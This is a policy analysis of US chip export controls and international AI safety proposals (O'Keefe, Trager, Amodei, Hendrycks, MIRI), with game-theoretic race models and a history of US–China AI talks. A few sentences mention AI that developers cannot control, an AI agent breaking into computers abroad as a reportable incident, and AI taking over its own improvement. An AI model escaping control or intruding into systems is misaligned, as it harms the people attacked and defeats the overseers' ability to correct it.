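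The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* finds that the United States generally depends more than China does on foreign suppliers for the materials that go into chips, particularly processed materials from China and Europe. China in turn relies heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand for materials. China is more dependent for the chips themselves, because it buys huge numbers of them abroad.

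Calculations based on value can also miss the kind of leverage Beijing has used. Nexperia's chips make up a tiny part of a car's price and would hardly show up in an input-output table, but a carmaker cannot finish the car without them.

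## Denying chips to non-members in proposals for AI safety agreements

Governments could also use control over chips to make AI development safer. Under several proposals, countries that regulate dangerous AI would share chips and other benefits with one another and withhold chips from those that don't regulate it. The usual model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and can obtain civilian nuclear technology in return.

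*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapted this bargain to AI chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed an organisation that would certify whole countries. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) aimed to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out a draft treaty that would halt work towards AI that far exceeds human abilities.

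| Proposal | Who may join | What members must do | Who checks | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Most states willing to comply, starting with the US and its allies | Regulate frontier AI, share its benefits, keep dangerous AI from outsiders | International experts, other members, intelligence services | Advanced chips, cloud computing and models |
| Trager and colleagues | Any country whose regulation passes an audit | License large models, their developers and data centres | An international body audits countries, which oversee their own firms | Sales to members and, optionally, chips |
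| Amodei | Democracies, then countries that support them | Back the coalition's strategy | No inspector named | Chips, chipmaking machines and a share of AI's benefits |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No membership | Track chips and guard model weights | National authorities | Chips, for terrorists and "small pariah states" |
| Scher and colleagues | Any state, with the US and China in charge | Stop large training runs and put nearly all AI chips under inspection | A technical body, plus American and Chinese inspectors | Chips and chipmaking machines, with sanctions possible |

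### Certifying a country's regulation

Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would test frontier models for specific dangerous capabilities before release. The agreement would not cover models without those capabilities. Countries that gain most from AI would help the others, for example with cash, subsidised access to models or computing capacity to run them. Each government would write the common standards into its own law, because O'Keefe doubts that any would let an international body regulate its AI industry directly. A country that broke the rules would risk being expelled and denied further chips.

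An expelled country would keep the chips it already had. O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefit-sharing could let a country leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and model weights. As a remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building chips that stop working unless their supplier regularly renews permission, but this mechanism would have to withstand a government trying to break it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing suitable mechanisms would take two to five years, with less secure versions possible within months.

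Trager and colleagues model their proposal on aviation regulation, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national regulators and the United States can bar a country's airlines if its regulator falls short. An International AI Organization would audit AI regulators in the same way. Participating states would refuse products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to send those countries chips. A certified country would have to license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 chips.

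In the stronger version of this scheme, a country must write the trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. A government that wanted to spare an offender would then have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate, whereas most treaties depend on governments being willing to punish offenders. Trager and colleagues cite research showing that treaties with trade provisions are more likely to achieve their aims. They acknowledge that if one large market left the agreement, others might follow.

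Certification requires members to share a standard, and existing rules provide only part of one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define which models their rules cover, but only the European Union and South Korea include a numerical trigger. A limit of 10^24 operations would therefore be new to most of them, and it would become outdated as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^24 operations using about 4 × 10^22.

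### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's coalition would secure its chip supply, develop powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support for its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer this offer to continued competition. An adversary could therefore end its exclusion if it stopped competing, but making its AI safer would not be enough.

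Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's January 2026 essay as a sequel. The new essay focuses much more on the dangers of AI, but Amodei still opposes selling chips to China. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, criticises him for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the strategy is against America's security interests, regardless of ethics. His main reason is that developers may build AI they cannot control, and winning the race would not protect anyone from that.

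*Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that if China saw a rival approaching overwhelming superiority, it might sabotage the rival's data centres before it had to accept the rival's terms. Hendrycks and colleagues made this argument against an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, but it applies equally to a coalition. They propose that both superpowers keep advanced AI, with the threat of sabotage deterring each from trying to dominate the other.

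The paper's chip controls are aimed at other groups, especially terrorists. Sellers would need licences that identify the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. The paper recommends urging China to guard its AI chips for the same reason. Yet its example of smuggling is a Singapore facility that sends chips illegally to China. The need to keep chips from terrorists does not by itself justify denying them to China, which the paper treats as a partner in that effort.

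### MIRI's draft treaty

The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about 1% of the size of a recent frontier run. Trager and colleagues would require a licence at the same level. Under the MIRI draft, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. BIS's November 2026 limit on rentals to Chinese companies is about 47 times as high. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because they would let developers achieve more with smaller runs.

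Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. China could therefore sign the treaty, buy Nvidia chips and still face an American veto on ASML machines. Scher and colleagues explain that the rule for machines is stricter because chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join, build chip factories and then leave.

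Under this treaty, both superpowers would stop training frontier models. Each would gain from the other's restraint, a benefit that chip sales cannot provide. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. Hendrycks and colleagues had already called a halt without verification "toothless". The MIRI draft includes detailed inspections to address that criticism, but it does not address their other objection, that armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid.

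### When joining pays

A government has reason to join an agreement of this kind when

A − C > X

where A is the value of access to chips and other benefits, C is the cost of complying, and X is what the country can achieve while excluded. As a hypothetical example, suppose access is worth 100, compliance costs 30, and the country can get 50 from its own chips, smuggling and rentals. Joining leaves it with 70, so it joins. If its own chip industry improved until X reached 80, it would stay out.

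This assumes that the country is admitted if it complies. The table uses the same invented numbers to compare that rule with one that excludes the country whatever it does.

| What decides access | X | If it complies | If it does not | Gain from complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 50 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Conduct | 10 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 10 | +60 |
| Nationality | 50 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 50 | −30 |
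| Nationality | 10 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 10 | −30 |

Tighter controls reduce X, the country's payoff without access to chips, from 50 to 10, which triples the reward for complying if access depends on conduct. If access depends on nationality, the controls leave the country worse off, but complying would still lower its payoff by 30 and bring nothing in return.

Real governments usually face something in between, because they cannot be sure that others will keep their promises. Let p be the chance of access if the country complies, and q the chance if it does not. Complying then pays when

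(p − q) × (A − X) > C

If X is 50, complying is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of access by more than 60 percentage points, but just over 33 points is enough if X is 10. Strict controls therefore make a credible offer of access more attractive, but they have no such effect if China believes it will be denied access even if it complies.

The formula also applies to friendly countries. A close ally that gets chips whatever it does has no more reason to comply than a rival that never gets them, because p equals q in both cases.

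C is the cost of complying minus the benefit of safer AI at home, so a country may adopt some safety rules without any reward. If that benefit were worth 35, complying would leave the country 5 better off. The example also leaves out rivalry. The United States might regard every chip that strengthens China as a loss to itself, and so might not make the offer even if China would accept it.

### Safety and the present controls

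US chip controls currently depend very little on how safely a buyer develops AI. A Chinese company faces the same licence policy whether or not it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and a Japanese company can generally buy chips either way. For Singapore and the four other newly controlled countries, BIS does consider how well the government prevents diversion, so licensing officials could consider safety too, although it would be harder to assess.

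Bargaining over trade has so far improved China's access to advanced chips. Beijing has had good reason to conclude that withholding rare earths and magnets gets results, but it has no comparable evidence that regulating AI would.

Exclusion may also have hurt China too little to secure a large concession from it. By the end of 2025, smuggled and rented chips had probably made up for most of the computing capacity that China lost to the controls. Because these chips were more expensive or less secure, A was still greater than X, but perhaps not by much. The new limits on rentals should widen the difference. But Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s suggests that it places little value on chips that Washington can cut off again.

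Congress may make it harder for a president to make China a credible offer. The MATCH Act's sponsors intend it to stop presidents from trading away the equipment controls. If it does, presidents will also be unable to lift those controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. Press accounts of the AI Overwatch Act likewise mention no exception if China agreed to inspections.

### Why judge buyers by country?

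Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of US allies. The best argument for such a rule is that a Chinese laboratory could meet every safety standard and still supply its models to the Chinese armed forces. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme would not prevent this, since it covers only civilian AI.

They therefore describe certification as necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, and expect governments to keep their other restrictions. China could then earn a certificate and still get no chips, so its only reason to comply would be that certification lets its companies sell AI products in members' markets.

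Promises about AI are also hard to check. An exporter can find out where a company has its headquarters, but not what a data centre will train next year. Scher and colleagues think inspectors will need continuous physical access at first. Without that access, a government could promise to train only safe models, receive the chips and then break that promise.

This is a good reason to refuse chips to a country that rejects inspections, but a much weaker reason to refuse them to one that accepts inspections. Under a permanent ban, China could not get chips by complying. The ban also encourages China to build its own chip industry, which raises X and eventually weakens the threat of exclusion. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be members, but warns that China would seriously weaken his scheme if it built an independent chip industry and stayed outside.

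Supporters of the controls could reply that Washington should keep them tight until inspections work, then offer China access to chips if it accepts inspections. There may be time for this, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia through 2028. But the plan works only if Beijing knows what would end its exclusion, and Washington has set no safety condition for ending it.

Renting out chips would be a less risky way to test such an offer. A data-centre operator can cut off a tenant who breaks the rules, but a government cannot easily recover a chip it has allowed into China. The MIRI draft would allow even non-members to rent chips in monitored facilities, although members could ban this. BIS could require safety tests and inspections for the large rentals it now licenses case by case. The military problem would remain, because a company could train a model in Malaysia and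 copy it to China.

### Members that exempt themselves

A government may enforce the rules much more strictly against outsiders than at home. O'Keefe expects that states may be lenient towards their leading AI companies for security reasons and would find it even harder to restrain their own projects. The certification scheme leaves a wider gap because it excludes AI that a state builds for sensitive purposes such as defence, so a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry without risking its certificate. Trager and colleagues accept this limit because they think states can agree on rules for civilian AI sooner, and that those rules could prepare the way for military ones.

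They also want the countries with the most advanced companies to do their own inspections, so that international inspectors do not learn trade secrets. The international body would check whether the national regulator was competent, but would have to rely on that regulator for much of its information about what happened inside laboratories.

The MIRI draft covers governments as well as companies, but the United States or China could block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, because such inspections need consensus on the Executive Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft's inspections are modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Under the MIRI draft, the two countries could still use their intelligence services and their inspectors at declared sites to check on each other.

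Amodei's coalition has less need for exemptions because his essay sets no limits on how its members develop AI. A lead might let them proceed more carefully, but they would also be trying to develop AI quickly, and the plan does not specify when they should slow down.

Expelling the United States from any of these agreements would be extremely difficult. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in principle withhold machines, processors and memory, but their companies depend on American parts, software and customers, and their governments depend on Washington for much of their security. Import bans are a more realistic penalty. If an American developer earned 30% of its revenue in countries that required certification, losing that business would hurt even if it could still buy all the chips it wanted. But those countries would have to risk American retaliation.

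The United States would also have to accept safety rules itself before it could credibly demand them of others. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, however, it and its partners committed to favouring growth over strict AI regulation.

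## Talking to China about AI risk while restricting its chips

None of these safety coalitions exists, but American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risk several times since 2024 while the chip controls were in force. People who want the talks to succeed disagree about whether the controls help. Some think a large American lead lets the United States be cautious and gives China a reason to bargain, while others think restricting China's access to chips makes it less willing to cooperate.

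### The case for a larger lead

The argument for keeping China behind has four steps:

1. Chip controls limit China's compute and so keep its laboratories behind.
2. A country that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken.
3. Its developers use the extra time to make AI safer.
4. China sees that it cannot win a race and prefers an agreement.

Chhabra (2025), a former White House official testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has long held this view while also worrying about an AI race. He told ChinaTalk that the two "aren't really opposed", because the race he worried about was one between equally matched countries.

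In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed that AI companies accept resident outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei would allow only a slowdown "limited by the lead" over Chinese projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) described the international coordination as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

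The measured lead of about seven months is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. Suppose American laboratories work at half their normal pace and Chinese ones do not slow down. The Chinese catch up after 14 months, when the Americans have made seven months' worth of progress. The slowdown has therefore gained seven months, exactly the original lead. In general:

time gained = L × (1 − a) ÷ (b − a)

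Here L is the lead, and a and b are the new American and Chinese speeds as fractions of the normal pace. If Chinese laboratories slowed to three-quarters of their normal pace because they had fewer American advances to copy, the time gained would double to 14 months.

ChinaTalk expects that if American companies held back new models for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because it has about nine times China's compute and that advantage will matter more as AI systems take over research. One objection he considers is the failure of export controls.

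The controls themselves probably account for only one to four months of China's delay, though tighter ones could add more.

China's wish for an agreement may also make Washington less willing to sign one. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, President Trump said in September that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire points to a different obstacle, saying China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, a wider gap might make Beijing more willing to negotiate, though nobody has shown how wide it would have to be.

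### The case against exclusion

Critics of the controls see a different sequence:

1. The controls cover chips for ordinary business as well as weapons, so Beijing concludes that Washington wants to hold China back.
2. It treats American safety proposals as part of the same effort.
3. It builds its own chip industry, and its laboratories take more risks to catch up.
4. The two countries then depend less on each other and have less to bargain with.

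Chinese reactions to Amodei's essay fit the first two steps. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the state-run Global Times used that phrase for his plan. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models, and the foreign ministry urged everyone to drop "fear-mongering and confrontation". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance.

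Such statements are imperfect evidence of what Beijing believes, because a government that wants fewer restrictions has reason to call them hostile whether or not it believes they are. But Amodei did ask for both cooperation and continued exclusion in the same essay. In the letter *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, but objects to leading with them in an offer to cooperate. He would start with the dangers both countries recognise.

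Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that a very large American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which said that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort. On this view, a wide lead meant to persuade China to negotiate could provoke it instead.

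The third step in this argument is the weakest. China had begun programmes to become self-sufficient in chips long before the controls, and its AI companies would compete with American ones even if they could buy every Nvidia product. The controls may have strengthened those motives, but lifting the controls would not remove the rivalry.

### What the race models find

Several researchers have used game theory to study how the gap between competitors affects the risks they take. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it.

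Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking does not pay as long as

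s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ ÷ e, or full safety if the lead exceeds the enmity. The invented values below show what happens if chip controls widen the lead, with and without increasing enmity.

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Controls widen the lead | 0.3 | 0.4 | 25% |
| Controls widen the lead and double the enmity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 63% |

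Both sides of the debate can therefore cite the same formula. Controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity. Nobody has measured enmity between the two countries, so the model cannot show which effect is larger. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that risk rises with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much the teams know about one another's capabilities.

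In this version the weaker team never wins, so it has no reason to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, considers what a trailing country might do when recklessness gives it a real chance of winning. A country that is behind may cut corners because it expects to lose a careful race, so a wider gap does not always make a race safer.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A wider lead improves the frontrunner's chance of winning, but uncertainty about the technology weakens the effect. Racing lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. The loser of a safe race gets a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

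Take a laggard that would certainly lose if both sides stopped, and count a disaster as 0. If racing alone gives it a probability p of winning, racing pays when

0.85 × (1 − W + pW) > 1 − W

If the winner's advantage is 0.5, the laggard races only if its chance of winning is above 18%. If the advantage is 0.9, a 2% chance is enough. A larger American lead lowers China's chance of winning, which favours restraint. But if exclusion convinces Beijing that losing would be ruinous, it may race even if it is unlikely to win.

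Who suffers the disaster also matters. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers move faster but risk only their own gains. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), research adds to a danger that everyone shares, and rivals see a new capability only after its developer deploys it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh with these features. In that model, racing can continue indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a mutual slowdown harder to sustain, and chip controls do not reveal them.

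The argument for keeping a lead also depends on how much extra time improves the chance of safe AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives that chance after τ years as 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning about safety. With λ at 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the chance is 39% after one year and 63% after two. The model assumes that λ is constant and the same for both sides. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability. A lead helps only if the leader slows down and uses the time for that research.

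### Geneva, Lima and China's own proposals

China set out its general position before the first bilateral talks. On 18 October 2023, a day after BIS expanded the chip controls, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for international cooperation on AI risk and opposed exclusive groups and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain.

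American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions and pressure on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement. The United States sent technology specialists, while a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. This suggests that Beijing saw AI partly as another issue in the wider relationship.

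The first concrete result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Existing chip controls had not prevented the agreement, and BIS issued its December 2024 controls only sixteen days later. The agreement was fairly easy to reach because neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and it included no inspections or limits on AI development. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests extending the principle to biological threats that AI could accelerate.

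In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and complained about the shortage of chips. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published an AI plan that called for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. China's proposals have thus linked safety to access to technology, which American policy has mostly treated as a separate issue.

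### The dialogue of September 2026 and the Shenzhen meeting

The two governments discussed AI again in September 2026, alongside trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, called the exchanges candid and constructive. At the Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a new dialogue was to meet by November.

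Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country.

Before leaving for China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out broader aims for the dialogue. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted the two sides to use it to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel.

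Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. Xinhua's less specific account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

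The meeting brought no known relief from the chip controls. The American rule on rented chips took effect the same day. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. Bessent said publicly afterwards that Washington had curtailed remote access to chips and that China was ordering few H200s. Accounts of the meeting do not show whether the two leaders bargained over chips.

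This record suggests that restrictions don't make talks impossible. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, but it is not known to have broken off AI talks over chips. A weaker version of the exclusion argument is still plausible, because the two sides have so far agreed only on steps that required them to give up little, and have accepted no limits on training or on the size of data centres. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

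### Whether the leader used its lead to slow down

The Trump administration treats the American lead in AI as a reason to keep going. In September Trump said the United States was ahead by at least a year, a longer lead than most tests show, and was "not going to be putting on brakes". Bessent has said American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

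American companies have gone somewhat further. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised to match that commitment. In November Amodei proposed legislation that includes speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These measures could make a slowdown easier to verify, but Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

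A lead over China may also not give the leading developer room to slow down. In the Armstrong model, the leader's safety depends on how far it is ahead of the next team, whatever that team's nationality. If the two strongest developers are OpenAI and Anthropic, chip controls don't widen the gap between them. An American company that slowed down alone would lose customers and researchers first to another American company. The controls can make room for a national slowdown, but the slowdown itself would require industry-wide rules or an agreement among companies.

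### Counting chips when China makes its own

A treaty that limited AI training would probably rely on counting chips, because inspectors can find a data centre more easily than an algorithm. Counting is simplest when most chips come from a few companies whose sales are on record. Inspectors could compare the number of chips sold to a country with the number its data centre operators declare, and investigate any difference.

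Smuggling makes this method less reliable because outsiders can only estimate how many chips have reached China. If Nvidia had sold the smuggled chips legally, its records would show much more precisely how many there were and who first bought them. The controls have kept some chips out of China but made some of those that arrived harder to count.

A separate Chinese industry creates a larger uncertainty. Suppose SMIC processed 10,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 910C, at 80 dies per wafer and two dies per chip. An inspector could count every wafer and still be unsure of the result:

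| Yield | Good dies a year | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.7 million | 860,000 chips |
| 40% | 3.8 million | 1.9 million chips |

The difference is about a million chips. A training run of 10^26 operations spread over a year would need only about 10,000 of them at 40% of peak speed. Counting HBM stacks is a second check, but it becomes less useful if China makes its own memory and keeps the yield secret. Inspectors would need access to the factories' test and packaging records.

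Satellites can help with large sites, as they did at Huawei's Horinger data centre, but they are much less useful for finding smaller clusters in ordinary buildings.

China's dependence on foreign suppliers provides other ways of checking. American chips could transmit their location, and a supplier could withhold deliveries if a buyer refused inspection. Foreign engineers who service lithography machines may also learn how many are running and where. Stopping that work would slow Chinese factories, but it would also remove outsiders who know something about their capacity.

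China has reason to refuse a check of this kind. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20. A chip that reports to an American company could reveal military sites or, in principle, let Washington switch it off. China might be more willing to accept equipment that engineers from both countries had designed and examined. It would also want to count American chips, and limits on its own imports would not allow that.

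NIPP (2026), a US defence-policy institute, argues that arms-control methods that count and cap weapons do not suit AI because it is a general-purpose capability. This objection is strong for models, which anyone can copy, but weaker for chips.

Delaying talks also carries a risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models verified restraint between a leading and a following country while compute keeps growing. In every version of the model that leaves time for an agreement, less time remains after 24 months than at the start. If that holds outside the model, a government that delays talks to build a larger lead may find an agreement harder to verify when it wants one.

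### Chip access as a concession

Washington could offer to relax controls in return for inspections, incident reports or limits on AI training. These concessions differ in how easily Washington could reverse them and in which countries' companies have borne the cost of the restrictions.

| Concession | If China broke the agreement | Who has borne the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips abroad | Operators could cut off access at once | Data-centre operators, mainly in Southeast Asia |
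| Finished AI chips | Suppliers could stop deliveries but not recover chips | Nvidia and AMD |
| High-bandwidth memory | Suppliers could stop deliveries, but China could use its stockpile | Mainly Samsung and other memory makers |
| Servicing | Factories would run into trouble over months | American toolmakers since 2022, and allied ones if the MATCH Act passes |
| New chipmaking machines | China could keep using them for years | ASML, Nikon, Tokyo Electron and American toolmakers |

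Beijing's limited interest in the H200 suggests that Washington would gain little by offering older processors. It might gain more by easing restrictions on memory, which Chinese negotiators have requested. But more memory would also let Huawei complete many more chips, reducing the value of every later American offer. Chip rentals would be the easiest concession to withdraw, but Beijing may value them less for that reason.

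Amodei's plan largely rules out this bargain, because he wants to keep the controls while negotiating on safety. China would then need other reasons to agree, such as American restraint or a lower risk of disaster. Those reasons could be enough for an incident hotline, but they are less likely to persuade Beijing to open its data centres to inspectors while its companies still cannot buy advanced chips.

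A deal on chips would also affect countries that took no part in negotiating it. If Washington gave up its limits on processors, Nvidia would regain Chinese customers while the Dutch company ASML still couldn't sell some of its machines in China. Dutch politicians already complain about that kind of inconsistency.

Trading away the limits on chipmaking machines in a deal with China would treat ASML and Tokyo Electron more fairly, but it might come too late to win back their Chinese customers. If an allied toolmaker gave up €1 billion a year in Chinese sales for three years, and buyers who accounted for 40% of those sales had switched to Chinese machines by the time the restriction ended, it would have lost €3 billion in sales and would continue to lose €400 million a year. Its government would then be harder to persuade the next time Washington asked it to restrict exports.

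The allies would also benefit if the agreement made AI safer, so some might accept that trade-off. But they would need to know in advance which restrictions were open to negotiation. Washington cannot promise China access to Dutch or Japanese chipmaking machines on its own, because those countries' governments issue the export licences.
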